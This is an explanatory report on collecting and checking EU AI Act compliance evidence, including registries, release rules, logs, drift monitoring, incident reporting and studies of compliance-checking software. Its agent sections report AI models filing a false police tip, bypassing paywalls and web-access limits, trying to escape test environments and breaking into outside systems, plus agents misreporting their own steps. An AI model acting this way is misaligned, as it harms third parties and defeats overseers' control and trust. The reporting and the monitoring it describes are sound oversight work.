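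The definition of foreseeable misuse already includes interaction with other AI systems, and recent incidents make it harder for a provider to claim that it didn't foresee such interaction. Uuk reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has cited a hack of the hosting site Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as the kind of incident likely to recur. The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their risk assessments after such incidents. The employer's scheduling agent is a much less serious case, and a simple safeguard is to deny it access to the applications, which leaves it very little information for ranking people.

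## Collecting compliance evidence from build to retirement

If the employer denies its scheduling agent access to the applications, it may have to prove two years later that it did so, and when, by which time staff may have forgotten the settings. Compliance automation is software that collects such evidence while people build and run a system, checks the evidence against rules, or drafts the required documents from it. Ordinary engineering produces much of the evidence for the CV tool. The hard part is linking each item to the version it describes. This link matters because a bias test of version 3.1 shows little about version 3.2.

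### One registry entry per version

A model registry is a database of a firm's models, with a separate entry for every version. The employer's AI inventory shows that it uses the CV tool, whereas the seller's registry shows what went into each release. An invented entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 3.2, built on 4 May |
| Training data | Dataset 7, 32,000 applications, with its digital fingerprint |
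| Code | Fingerprint of the exact code that trained the ranking component |
| Language model | Developer's name and the dated release |
| Tests | Age bias, misread CVs; dates and full results |
| Approval | Signatory, date, conditions |
| Status | In use at four customers |

Software can fill in most of these fields. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes a tool that developers can add to existing training code with a few extra lines. While the code runs, seven probes collect evidence, including fingerprints of the data and the finished model, a list of the software components, and details of the machine it runs on. The tool links this evidence to specific articles of the AI Act and saves it in a NIST format that other programs can read.

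With such a record, the seller can trace version 3.2 to dataset 7, but a fingerprint can't show whether the labels were fair. Fingerprints also don't help with the licensed language model, which runs on the developer's computers, so the seller can record only the developer's version name for it.

### A rule that blocks a release

Software firms commonly use an automated pipeline that builds, tests and ships each new version. A release rule is one more step in that pipeline. It reads the registry entry and stops the release if a record is missing or a result is too poor. For the CV tool, one such rule could be:

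```
RULE: may this version of the CV tool go to customers?

entry = registry entry for this version

BLOCK if entry has no dataset version
BLOCK if entry has no age-bias test
BLOCK if the age-bias test used a different version of the tool
BLOCK if the test included fewer than 400 applicants over 50

ratio = pass rate of over-50s / pass rate of everyone else

BLOCK if ratio is below 0.80 and entry has no signed explanation
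BLOCK if the authorised person has not signed since the last test

Otherwise ALLOW

In every case, save the result, the reason, the time
and the version of this rule
```

The seller chose the figures 400 and 0.80 itself. The version that produced a ratio of 0.70 in the employer's trial would fail unless someone signed an explanation of the gap.

The rule checks that a test result exists before checking the score. In many programming languages, testing whether a missing number is below 0.80 does not return "true", so a rule that blocked only scores below 0.80 would let through an untested version. The seller also has to control who can edit the rule. A developer facing a launch deadline could lower the threshold from 0.80 to 0.65, so a second person should approve any edit. If an urgent repair can't wait for the full tests, a named executive can override the block, and the override is recorded.

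Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, wrote 43 such pass/fail checks for generative AI and matched them to articles of the Act. Some run before release and others while the system is in use. The Act requires "appropriate" robustness without giving a number, so the checks require the firm to set its own and justify it. The threshold for resistance to attacks is either a minimum for the field or the performance claimed in the technical documentation less a tolerated drop, whichever is higher. The seller could set the threshold for its check for misread CVs the same way. If it claims to catch 97% of them and tolerates a drop of three points, the result is 94%, so a minimum of 95% would become the threshold. An authority may still reject the number, but it can see how the firm arrived at it.

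### Which record serves which duty

The same records help meet several duties under the Act, all of which will apply to the CV tool from December 2027 unless the old-design exemption covers it.

| Evidence | Duty | Who is responsible | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, data, test reports, list of changes | Technical documentation, Article 11 and Annex IV | Seller | Keep for 10 years after the system goes on the market |
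| Automatic record of events | Logs, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Whichever firm controls the logs | Keep for at least six months |
| Pass rates, errors, complaints | Monitoring after sale, Article 72 | Seller, with data from customers | For as long as the system is in use |
| What happened, to whom, and in which version | Serious incident reports, Article 73 | Seller | Report within 2, 10 or 15 days |

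After the sale, the seller must keep the technical documentation up to date. A program can copy version numbers, dataset sizes and test results from the registry into the document, which avoids typing errors and figures left over from an old release. *TechOps* (2025) offers templates for the AI Act's documentation that cover a system from design to monitoring after sale. Small firms may use a simplified form that the Commission has to create. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, the outside bodies that assess some systems must accept this form.

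Software can't fill in the reasons for choices such as using interview invitations as labels. A language model will draft a plausible reason if nobody supplies the real one, so the engineer who made the choice should write or correct that part. Annex IV also requires the people responsible to date and sign the test reports.

The seller should save a fixed copy of the document with each release. If the document shows only the latest figures, nobody can tell what the seller knew when a customer bought an earlier version. A seller that puts the tool on the market in January 2028 must keep the files until January 2038, even if it withdraws the tool in 2030. A small firm may not last that long, so under the Act, member states set the conditions for keeping the files available after a bankruptcy. The employer may prefer to ask for its own copy in the contract.

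### What the logs record, and for how long

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log has to help people spot risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and oversee it in use. The Act sets minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. For the CV tool, a useful entry would contain the time, the version, the vacancy, a code for the applicant, the score and rank, and what the recruiter did next. Without the last item, nobody could tell whether recruiters ever depart from the ranking.

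If the tool runs on the seller's servers, the seller alone may control the logs, and the employer would depend on the seller for evidence about its own hiring. The contract should therefore let the employer download the logs. The instructions must explain, where relevant, how to collect and interpret them.

The logs must be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If an applicant is turned down in January and complains in September, an employer that deleted the log in July can show that the tool passed its tests, but not how it ranked that person. Data protection law's deletion rule also covers these logs, so a sensible approach would be to keep them until the deadline for a discrimination claim has passed and limit access to the few people who investigate complaints.

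### Monitoring with the population stability index

Article 72 requires the seller to collect and analyse data on how the tool performs throughout its life, following a written plan. The first thing to check is whether the tool still receives the kind of applications it was tested on. The population stability index, long used in credit scoring, measures how far a set of shares has moved:

PSI = sum of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

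Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the seller groups applicants by years of experience and compares this month's applicants with those in its tests:

| Experience | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| 5 to 15 years | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Over 15 years | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

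The index is about 0.063. By convention, a value below 0.1 needs no action, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 should be checked, and anything higher indicates a large change. The result therefore requires no action, even though the share of very experienced applicants has grown by half. That growth matters a good deal if the tool is weakest on long CVs.

The index can also be zero while the tool gets much worse for one group. For example, suppose 240 of 1,000 applicants are over 50. At launch, 72 of the older applicants and 228 of the 760 others pass, which is 30% of each group. Six months later, 48 older applicants and 252 others pass. The total is still 300, so an index calculated on the shares who pass and fail is 0. But the pass rate for over-50s fell to 20%, while the rate for everyone else rose to 33%.

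The index also doesn't measure accuracy. If a new exam replaces an old one and the tool doesn't recognise it, the mix of applicants may look the same while the rankings get worse. The weekly review of a sample of low-ranked CVs by the employer's recruiter is better evidence, because it checks for mistakes directly.

Small samples cause the opposite problem. With ten groups and only 100 new applicants, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.09, so false alarms will be common. A seller should keep comparing new applicants with those in the original tests rather than with the previous month's, because a slow change may never trigger a month-to-month alarm even if it adds up to a large one over two years.

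The seller can't do much of this alone, because the employer deals with the applicants and makes the interview decisions. The Act requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant", which is vague. A contract can be more precise, for instance by requiring the employer to report monthly pass rates by job and age group, without names.

### When a change reopens the assessment

Under Article 3 of the Act, a change made after a system goes on the market is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43 then requires a new conformity assessment. For the CV tool, the results would probably be:

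| Change | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New colours on the recruiter's screen | No | Compliance and purpose stay the same |
| Quarterly retraining, within limits set in the original assessment | No | The seller planned it |
| Retraining that takes the tool outside those limits | Probably, if released | The plan didn't cover it, and compliance may suffer |
| The supplier replaces the language model | Depends on the tests | The new model may change error rates or bias |
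| Sale to hospitals for ranking nurses | Yes | The intended purpose is new |

The seller can save a lot of work by describing in the original assessment how often it will retrain the model, on what kind of data, and which results a new version must achieve. The plan has to be specific. An authority is unlikely to accept "We may improve the model from time to time", because that would cover any change.

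A supplier's model swap is harder to handle because the seller may not know about it. The seller should pay for access to a fixed release where the supplier offers one, and require notice before the supplier withdraws it. The seller can also run the same 500 test CVs through the tool every night and compare the rankings. Language models can give slightly different answers to the same input, so the seller first has to measure how much the rankings normally vary from night to night.

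Changes to the data a system looks up can matter as much as changes to the model. Paul and Nandy examined a chatbot for regulated financial advice that drew its answers from 84,000 documents. The firm rebuilt this collection every week without reassessing the system. Over six weeks that included three of these rebuilds, the rate of made-up answers to 500 fixed questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. Paul and Nandy argue that such a rebuild falls outside the legal definition because the model itself hasn't changed. That reading looks too narrow, because the definition concerns changes to the system, and a rebuild that more than doubles the error rate could well affect compliance.

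Their remedy makes sense either way. The software compares the fingerprint of the current documents with the one on file and triggers new tests within hours if they differ. For the CV tool, it would check the list of recognised qualifications in the same way. Firms should test an update without waiting for lawyers to agree on whether it was "substantial".

The employer can also trigger a new assessment. If it adjusts the tool using data on its own past hires, and the change amounts to a substantial modification, the employer becomes the provider. Its contract manager should know this before an engineer offers to tune the rankings.

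### Deadlines for serious incidents

The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, the category most relevant to recruitment. A&O Shearman gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example in finance, and discriminatory rejection of job applicants seems very similar.

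Article 73 requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and sets these outer limits:

| Incident | Latest report after the firm becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach that harms people's collective interests across several member states. The CV tool could cause one if the same update unlawfully ranked older applicants lower at customers in France, Poland and Spain. The seller may then have two days to report it rather than fifteen.

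The first report may be incomplete, but by then the seller needs to know which version was running, which customers had it, and roughly how many applicants it ranked. A good registry can supply all that in an hour. Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The seller should therefore save an untouched copy and then have customers switch off the rankings, even if its engineers want to repair the fault at once.

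It is less clear when a firm "becomes aware", since the seller may spend weeks checking whether a low pass rate for over-50s amounts to discrimination. Recording the date of each alarm and each step of the investigation makes it harder to pretend later that nobody suspected anything. If the employer identifies a serious incident, it must also immediately tell the seller, and then the authorities.

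In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance on these reports and a template for them. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the template has five sections and is meant to give authorities across the EU comparable data. The seller could fill in the template now for an imaginary incident to see which facts it can't find.

### What agents add to the record

A log of scores and ranks is enough for a tool that only ranks, but an agent also acts, so its record has to show what it did, in what order, and with whose permission. For the employer's scheduling agent, each entry should contain the instruction, who gave it, the program the agent used (such as email or the calendar), the exact content it sent, and the result. A separate record should list the agent's permissions and every change to them, because its access today may be wider than it was on the day of an incident.

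The software that connects the agent to the email system should write this log, and the agent should not be able to edit it. An agent's own summary is weak evidence, since a language model can leave out a step or describe one it never took.

Somebody must also be able to stop the agent. Article 14 requires a stop button or something similar for high-risk systems, where this is appropriate and proportionate. A scheduling agent usually falls outside that rule, but the employer would be foolish to run one without a stop button. If the agent sends ten emails a second and a person needs 40 seconds to notice a mistake and press the button, 400 emails will already have gone out, so a limit of 20 emails an hour would help more than a faster button.

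Paul and Nandy sort an agent's actions into three kinds. A person must approve irreversible actions before the agent takes them. The agent can take reversible actions that carry some risk without approval, but they then go into a queue for review. The rest get only random checks. The scheduling agent would need approval before rejecting anyone, while someone would review its room bookings later and occasionally check its routine reminders.

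Software can also try to stop dangerous actions before a person sees them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, by the AI developer Anthropic, describes a program that looks for unexpected internet access and for attempts by Anthropic's models to escape a test environment. Anthropic says the program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't show how many attempts the program misses.

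### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

An incident at Anthropic shows how long an unwanted action can go unnoticed in the records. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form as though it might have information about a case.

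Anthropic learned of the false tip on 28 September, according to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) says Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, although Landymore gives 8 October. Detection took 72 days and notification about another nine. The police, who had not known about the tip, then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, which independently confirmed the submission. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

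Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended action: submitting sensitive forms, running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, getting around restrictions to reach data behind a token or fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on the model's web access. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

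A reporting deadline like the one in Article 73 would not have shortened the 72 days, because the deadline runs only from when a firm becomes aware of an incident. The nine days that followed would have met a 15-day limit, though Article 73 itself wouldn't apply to an internal test like this one. Fast detection depends on someone checking the records soon after the event and knowing what to look for.

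That summer, Anthropic had been searching its records for a more serious problem, cases in which models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three such cases. The scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across these in August and found a fourth break-in, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, finding no other case as severe.

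The false tip doesn't contradict that result, since Anthropic rates its October cases as significantly less severe. But the company found the tip only 19 days after publishing the assessment. Using one Claude model to review the actions of others is probably the only practical way to read 9.2 million transcripts, but the reviewer may share some of their blind spots, so people should read a random sample of the transcripts that neither pass flagged.

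### Testing whether a control works

Most automated evidence shows that a control ran, but not whether it worked. Suppose the employer's log records that the overseer reviewed 60 low-ranked CVs this week, found no mistakes, and opened all 60 within four minutes. The log is accurate and the review meets the condition for approval on paper, but she spent only about four seconds on each CV, which is probably too little time to catch mistakes.

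Planting known faults is a good way to measure how well a check works. The employer could take 20 CVs that experienced recruiters agree deserve an interview and mix them among the low-ranked ones over several weeks. If the overseer spots only 12, she is catching about 60% of such mistakes, so a week in which she finds three real ones probably contained about five. The seller can test its layout check the same way, using CVs the check should catch, and can submit a registry entry that lacks a bias test to see whether the rule blocks the release.

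Sample size can also mislead people. Staff reviewed 50 of the advice chatbot's 12,000 daily answers, or 0.4%, and Paul and Nandy's software flagged this as far too low to detect a 5% drop in quality. But whether 50 is enough depends on what the firm wants to know, not on the percentage. If 5% of answers are bad, a careful reader of 50 has a 92% chance of finding at least one. Estimating the error rate to within five percentage points might require about 385 answers.

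Paul and Nandy also compared their software with a manual audit of the chatbot by lawyers and engineers. Both methods found the same eight problems. The manual audit took 72 hours and the software audit took 18, including 14 that people spent reviewing the failures the software had flagged. The comparison covers only two systems, and the software's developers ran it themselves. Because the software was judged against the manual audit, the results would not show a problem that both methods missed. Paul and Nandy warn that passing the checks shows only that a system meets the criteria written into them. For example, the seller's release rule does not cover career gaps, so a version that marks them down would still pass.

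## How well software judges compliance

A release rule like the seller's compares test results with thresholds that someone at the firm chose. Compliance checkers have the harder task of judging an AI system against the law itself. They take a description of the system and report which legal duties apply or are unmet. Many are free and some are popular. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 344,000 visits to one of them in May 2026. A mistake in a checker like that could mislead thousands of firms in the same way.

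### Four kinds of checker

A branching questionnaire is a decision tree in which each answer determines the next question. The seller of the CV tool might answer that it develops the system, that it sells in the EU, that the tool does nothing on the list of banned practices, and that recruiters use it to rank applicants. Those answers lead to a "high-risk" classification. The people who built the tree interpreted the law in advance, so the classification depends on their interpretation and on the seller's answers.

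With a fixed questionnaire, every user answers the same questions, usually with yes or no. This is quick, but users can't add facts that the questions don't cover. One such questionnaire also turns the answers into a compliance score, although nobody has tested the system.

With a chat assistant, the seller describes the tool in ordinary language and a language model usually writes the verdict, often after looking up relevant passages of the Act. The verdict can vary with the underlying model. When Tao and colleagues gave one assistant the same description twice, it wrongly classified the system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o and correctly classified it as high-risk when running on the newer GPT-5. In another conversation, the assistant dropped a wrong verdict when the user objected, but it may also drop a correct one under the same pressure.

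The fourth kind of tool works from evidence. One tests a language model and converts the results into scores. Another breaks the Act down into a network of linked requirements, derives a checklist from it, and checks the user's uploaded documents for missing items. These tools rely less on the user's own summary, but a small firm may have neither the documents nor anyone who can interpret the results.

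Tao and colleagues studied 12 checkers and found that none tested whether the user's answers were complete or consistent. A salesperson who thinks only the police do "profiling" could answer "no" when asked whether the CV tool does it, and the checker might then classify the tool as exempt.

### What free checkers cover

Tao and colleagues searched the web, GitHub, LinkedIn and the store for custom versions of ChatGPT, and found 45 checkers, which they inspected in September 2025. They kept 12 that were open to the public, carried out an actual assessment, had a fair number of users and followed the final text of the Act. Six were branching questionnaires (one of them from the European Commission), and there were two of each other kind. They then recorded which articles each checker covered:

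| Subject | Article | Checkers covering it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 5 | 10 |
| High-risk classification | 6 | 10 |
| Transparency duties | 50 | 9 |
| Risk management, data, technical documentation, instructions for deployers, human oversight | 9, 10, 11, 13, 14 | 5 each |
| Logs; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 12; 15 | 4 each |
| Deployers' duties | 26 | 5 |
| Fundamental rights assessment; registration | 27; 49 | 3 each |

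None of the six branching questionnaires covers any of Articles 9 to 15. A few questions can often establish that a tool ranks job applicants, but not whether its training data are representative. Even the lower figures overstate coverage, because they include chat assistants, which can discuss almost any article if the user knows to ask about it. The seller will therefore probably learn that its tool is high-risk, but is much less likely to learn whether it meets the requirements that apply as a result.

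Tao and colleagues also wrote six scenarios: emotion recognition at work, CV screening, a shop's chatbot, a general-purpose model, a spam filter and a model used only for research. They entered each one into the eight checkers' questionnaires, which produced 48 reports. Average report length ranged from 46 words for one checker to 1,023 for another. All eight checkers gave a risk level and listed duties, but only four established whether the user was a provider or a deployer. This omission is serious for the CV tool because the seller and the employer have very different duties.

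Tao and colleagues measured how definite the reports were by counting the sentences that contained at least one of 213 hedging words, such as "may" or "likely". On average, 65% of a report's sentences were hedged, compared with roughly 13% to 23% in collections of scientific writing, although legal advice has more reason to be conditional. Counting words also doesn't separate useful caution from evasion. A seller who reads "your tool is exempt if it only reformats CVs, but high-risk if it scores them" learns which fact to check, but would get no help from "your tool may be high-risk".

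A second measure is the share of sentences with words like "must", "should" and "need" that give no practical step. The average was 0.840. A sentence telling the user to follow the transparency obligations in Article 50 counts as a failure because it names a duty without explaining how to meet it. If statements of duty also count as actionable, the figure drops to 0.326. The lower figure seems fairer if the checker is only meant to identify the applicable duties, and the higher one if a firm wants to work directly from the report.

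Tao and colleagues found clear mistakes, but they don't give an error rate because they did not set a definitive legal answer for every output. One checker classified any real-time biometric identification as prohibited, though the ban concerns its use by law enforcement in public places. They tested only free services, so the results don't cover the paid platforms that large firms connect to their own records.

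### From questionnaire answers to typed gaps

*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious system, built at the travel technology company Amadeus. The system reads a firm's answers to a compliance questionnaire and names the precise defect, called a typed gap. A finding of "Accuracy: non-compliant" is vague because a firm might measure accuracy without setting a pass mark, or might measure it carefully before launch and never again, and these problems need different remedies. The system recognizes 20 gap types in four areas: accuracy, robustness, logging and human oversight.

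Suppose the seller of the CV tool writes: "Yes, we measured ranking quality before launch. Live monitoring is on the roadmap." The process goes roughly like this:

1. The user supplies a profile of the system, including the kind of AI, the firm's role and the risk level. This excludes gap types that can't apply.
2. Fixed rules search each answer for telltale phrases. Wording that indicates a working control suppresses a gap, unless a word like "partially" or "roadmap" undercuts it. Wording that indicates a missing control triggers one. A different kind of rule compares the firm's log retention period with the six-month minimum.
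3. If no rule fires and the answer is ambiguous, a language model classifies it, choosing only from the 20 types. A language model also writes a one-sentence explanation for each gap that the rules found.
4. A language model then reads all the answers together and removes any gap that another answer clearly disproves. If the seller describes its live monitoring in full under a different question, the monitoring gap disappears.
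5. The software ranks possible remedies from a catalogue, and a language model adapts the top five to the system.

The ranking formula in the last step is 0.55 × text match + 0.25 × fit with the kind of AI − 0.20 × effort. Text match and fit can reach 1, but effort never exceeds 0.3, so it lowers a remedy's score by at most 0.06 points. A remedy that shares many words with the gap therefore ranks above one that only takes less effort.

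Two experts marked 37 gaps in the test questionnaires. The published rates imply that the software flagged 40 gaps, 32 of them correctly. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 32 ÷ 40 = 0.800. Recall, the share of real gaps that the software finds, is 32 ÷ 37 = 0.865. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.831. F1 is low if either is low, so software can't score well by flagging everything. The best alternative, GPT-4o with a few worked examples, flagged 53 gaps and got 24 right, for an F1 of 0.533.

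Rules settled 68% of the cases. They did best on log retention, because comparing three months with six requires arithmetic. Their F1 there was 1.00, against 0.23 for a program that searched for similar text. In preliminary tests, the fourth step cut false positives from 69% to 12%, but at its most aggressive setting recall fell from 1.000 to 0.710. Of the software's top five remedies, 87% were relevant, but they included only 28% of the actions the experts had listed, partly because the software stops at five.

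These results are good, but the test was small. It covered 41 questionnaire items from nine systems, and 15 of the items concerned a single image-recognition system. With 37 gaps, the true recall could easily be anywhere from 72% to 94%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the advantage over a current model may be much smaller. The experts marked the answers using the developers' own list of gap types, so a problem missing from the list could not count against the software. The test included no data governance gaps, which leaves out most of what could go wrong with the CV tool's training data. All the evidence was self-reported, so if the seller falsely claims to check the rankings every month, the software cannot detect it.

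### Eighteen real failures in 56 alarms

Even good compliance software can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an employer has 400 controls across its AI systems, such as "a recruiter reads 60 low-ranked CVs a week", and 20 of them are failing. Software that catches 90% of failing controls and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones would flag 18 failing controls and 38 sound ones.

| | Failing | Sound | Total |
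|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 38 | 56 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 342 | 344 |
| Total | 20 | 380 | 400 |

Only 18 of the 56 alarms (32%) are real. The software wrongly flags a modest share of sound controls, but there are 19 times as many sound controls as failing ones. If 80 controls were failing, the same software would raise 104 alarms, of which 72 (69%) would be real. The questionnaires that Driouich and colleagues used contained almost as many gaps as questions. At a firm with few gaps, their system's precision would probably be well below 0.800.

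Overall accuracy is a poor guide when failures are rare. This software judges 360 of the 400 controls correctly, or 90%, but a program that approved everything would be right 95% of the time and find no failures. A buyer should ask a vendor for both error rates, then combine them with its own estimate of how many controls are failing to work out how many alarms to expect.

The software is still well worth using in this example. If each review takes half an hour, checking the 56 alarms takes 28 hours, compared with 200 for all 400 controls. Reviewers who picked 56 controls at random would find about three failures instead of 18. But after a dozen false alarms in a row, reviewers may start to dismiss the rest without looking.

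The two failures the software missed are harder to find. If staff also read a random 50 of the 344 unflagged controls, they have only about a 27% chance of finding at least one of them. It makes more sense for staff to check the controls that protect applicants most, such as the weekly review of low-ranked CVs, whether or not the software flags them.

### Testing the model instead of the paperwork

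COMPL-AI, one of the evidence-based tools in the study of checkers, tests language models directly. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, translated six ethical principles in the Act's recitals into technical requirements and chose public benchmarks for those they could measure. The Act requires robustness, for example, so they measured how a model's exam results changed when the questions contained spelling mistakes. To test the duty to disclose AI, they wrote 74 scenarios and counted how often the model denied being human. *VERA* (2026), which presents a dashboard for such evaluations, counts benchmarks for 12 of the 18 requirements. Explainability has no benchmark because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure it.

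Twelve models tested in 2024 scored between 0.72 and 0.84 out of 1 overall, and none scored above 0.68 for fairness. All 12 got a perfect score for protecting personal data because the test could not detect memorised data in any of them. A perfect score may therefore simply mean that the test was too weak to find a problem.

Guldimann and colleagues state that their results have no legal force, but this caveat is easy to overlook. INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia that helped to create COMPL-AI, later announced "serious compliance gaps" in two distilled DeepSeek models, which are small models trained to imitate a larger one. According to eeNews Europe's *LatticeFlow AI finds EU AI Act compliance gaps in DeepSeek models*, the two came last on the COMPL-AI leaderboard for cybersecurity. Their ranking may be a good reason to avoid them, but it doesn't establish a breach of the Act. The Act's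 cybersecurity duties apply to high-risk systems and to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a low score doesn't place a small model in either category.

The seller of the CV tool could use such scores to choose between language models, but would still have to test the tool itself, because COMPL-AI doesn't examine the ranking component. One COMPL-AI fairness test measures whether a model's guesses about people's income depend on their sex. The seller would learn almost nothing from the result about how the tool ranks a 58-year-old accountant.

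LARA, a newer tool from the non-profit foundation Aithos, tests how models behave as agents. It places a model in a simulated job where it can reach its goal only by breaking one of ten provisions of the GDPR or the AI Act. A second AI plays the user and pressures the model, and three AI judges then read the conversation alongside the law. Across more than 3,000 runs, the average compliance rates of 12 models ranged from 7% to 54%. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate, while the model from the European developer Mistral complied 12% of the time. MolTrust (2026), a company blog, reported that by 8 June the newer Claude Opus 4.8 led with 63%.

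Aithos presents these rates as a comparison between models. They don't predict how often an agent would break the law in an ordinary office, because nobody told the agents to obey the law and the AI applying the pressure could read their internal reasoning.

Some of the verdicts are also open to dispute. Every model failed the scenario in which a team leader asks for an overview of employees' engagement based on their workplace communications. Aithos treats this as banned emotion recognition, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices limit that ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. If the agent read only written messages, Article 5 probably didn't prohibit its behaviour, though the behaviour may well have breached data protection law. The AI judges agreed with human reviewers 96.7% of the time, but this can't show that they were right if both relied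 on the same doubtful reading. Nachez's claim in *With LARA, the regulatory risk of LLMs becomes an audit artifact* that the legal risk is becoming "measurable, documentable, and enforceable" seems premature for now.

### Language models as compliance assessors

Language models can also assess a system's documentation, much as an auditor would. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tests how well they do this. The test needed documents with known faults, and real ones are mostly confidential, so the researchers had a language model write 120 excerpts about invented high-risk systems, including some for hiring. They instructed it to build breaches of particular articles into many of the excerpts. Three people with legal training and ten language models then rated each excerpt's probable compliance from 1 to 5.

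Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts' median rating. It was within one point on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts, and its weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.863. GPT-5 reached 0.849. The weakest model, o3 mini, reached 0.624. It rated 54.2% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and only 1.7% lower. Overrating compliance is the more dangerous error for a firm. Asking another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh made it less lenient but worsened its ratings in other respects. A buyer should therefore ask which model a compliance product runs on, and retest the product when the vendor changes the model.

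All ten models are now old, and current ones may well do better, but the improvement would be hard to measure with this test. The experts' agreement with each other was only 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they rated one credit-scoring excerpt 1, 5 and 5. Once a model is about as close to the experts' median rating as a good lawyer is, a higher score may mean only that it has learned this group's preferences. The excerpts also contain only what an invented provider chose to write. A real provider could revise its documents until the software approved them, without changing the system.

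A test from November 2026 used newer models and simpler tasks. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, put 110 questions about the Act to five specialised assistants and three general-purpose systems. An answer counted as fully correct only if it met every criterion the question's author had set. In a harder round, each question followed a long conversation, and a simulated user then objected to the first answer.

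| System | Fully correct | Fully correct in the harder round |
|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI (specialised) | 90.3% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.5 with retrieved passages | 89.4% | 89.1% |
| Pharos Labs (specialised) | 89.1% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89.1% | 84.8% |
| Weakest specialised assistant | 62.7% | 61.8% |

Ansvar AI and Pharos Labs were the only specialised assistants to beat all three general-purpose systems overall. Their lead came mostly from precise citations, brevity and speed, which the overall score rewards along with correctness. GPT-5.5 with a simple search of its source text matched them on correctness. The weakest assistant got more than a third of the questions at least partly wrong, yet its answers sounded just as professional. Across all systems, 99.2% of tone judgments were passes, so a user can't spot a bad answer by its style.

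The answer key isn't always right either. One question asked whether software that only structures or deduplicates information for a use listed in Annex III is high-risk. The key required a clear "no", so "not necessarily" counted as wrong, and 45 of 48 judgments on this point were fails. But "not necessarily" seems the better answer, because such software is high-risk if it profiles people. Virgolin and colleagues accept that this criterion may partly reflect the author's preference. Their test also uses the law as of 1 May 2026. One question covers the Article 10(5) rules on using sensitive data to detect bias, which the July amendment moved and widened. An assistant that correctly applies the amended law could therefore lose marks.

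Risk classification alone has been tested less thoroughly. Davvetas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *TAI Scan Tool*, built an assistant that needs only a system's role, field, type, data and intended use. It predicted the right risk level in all four scenarios they tried. For a video game character, it correctly returned "low-risk" but also listed ten articles as relevant, including those on risk management and human oversight, which apply to high-risk systems. A small games studio that followed the list could waste weeks on requirements that don't apply to it.

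### Which judgements to hand over

Automation is most attractive to firms that would otherwise not check compliance. Marino and colleagues cite estimates of up to two and a half days and €7,500 for assessing one system, and a company of twelve people may not have a lawyer to do it. Software can also check all 400 controls every night, while an auditor checks a sample once a year. Fixed rules also treat identical answers the same way, which tired assessors often fail to do. Chat assistants lose much of this consistency.

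The main objection is that people stop checking once software gives a verdict. Tao and colleagues warn of a "false sense of compliance", and Driouich and colleagues give much the same warning about their own system. A seller may take a report marked "low risk" as settling a question about its tool that it would otherwise know was open. Users can also repeat a check until they get the answer they want. If a chat assistant wrongly clears the CV tool one time in ten, a seller who asks in ten separate chats has about a 65% chance of getting at least one clearance to put on file. Anyone who pastes an unreleased product's design into a free checker may also be disclosing trade secrets.

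The objection is plausible, but these studies can't show whether checkers make firms more careless or get them to start work they would otherwise have skipped, because they measured the software's output and did not follow the people who relied on it. They do show that the software makes errors often enough to matter.

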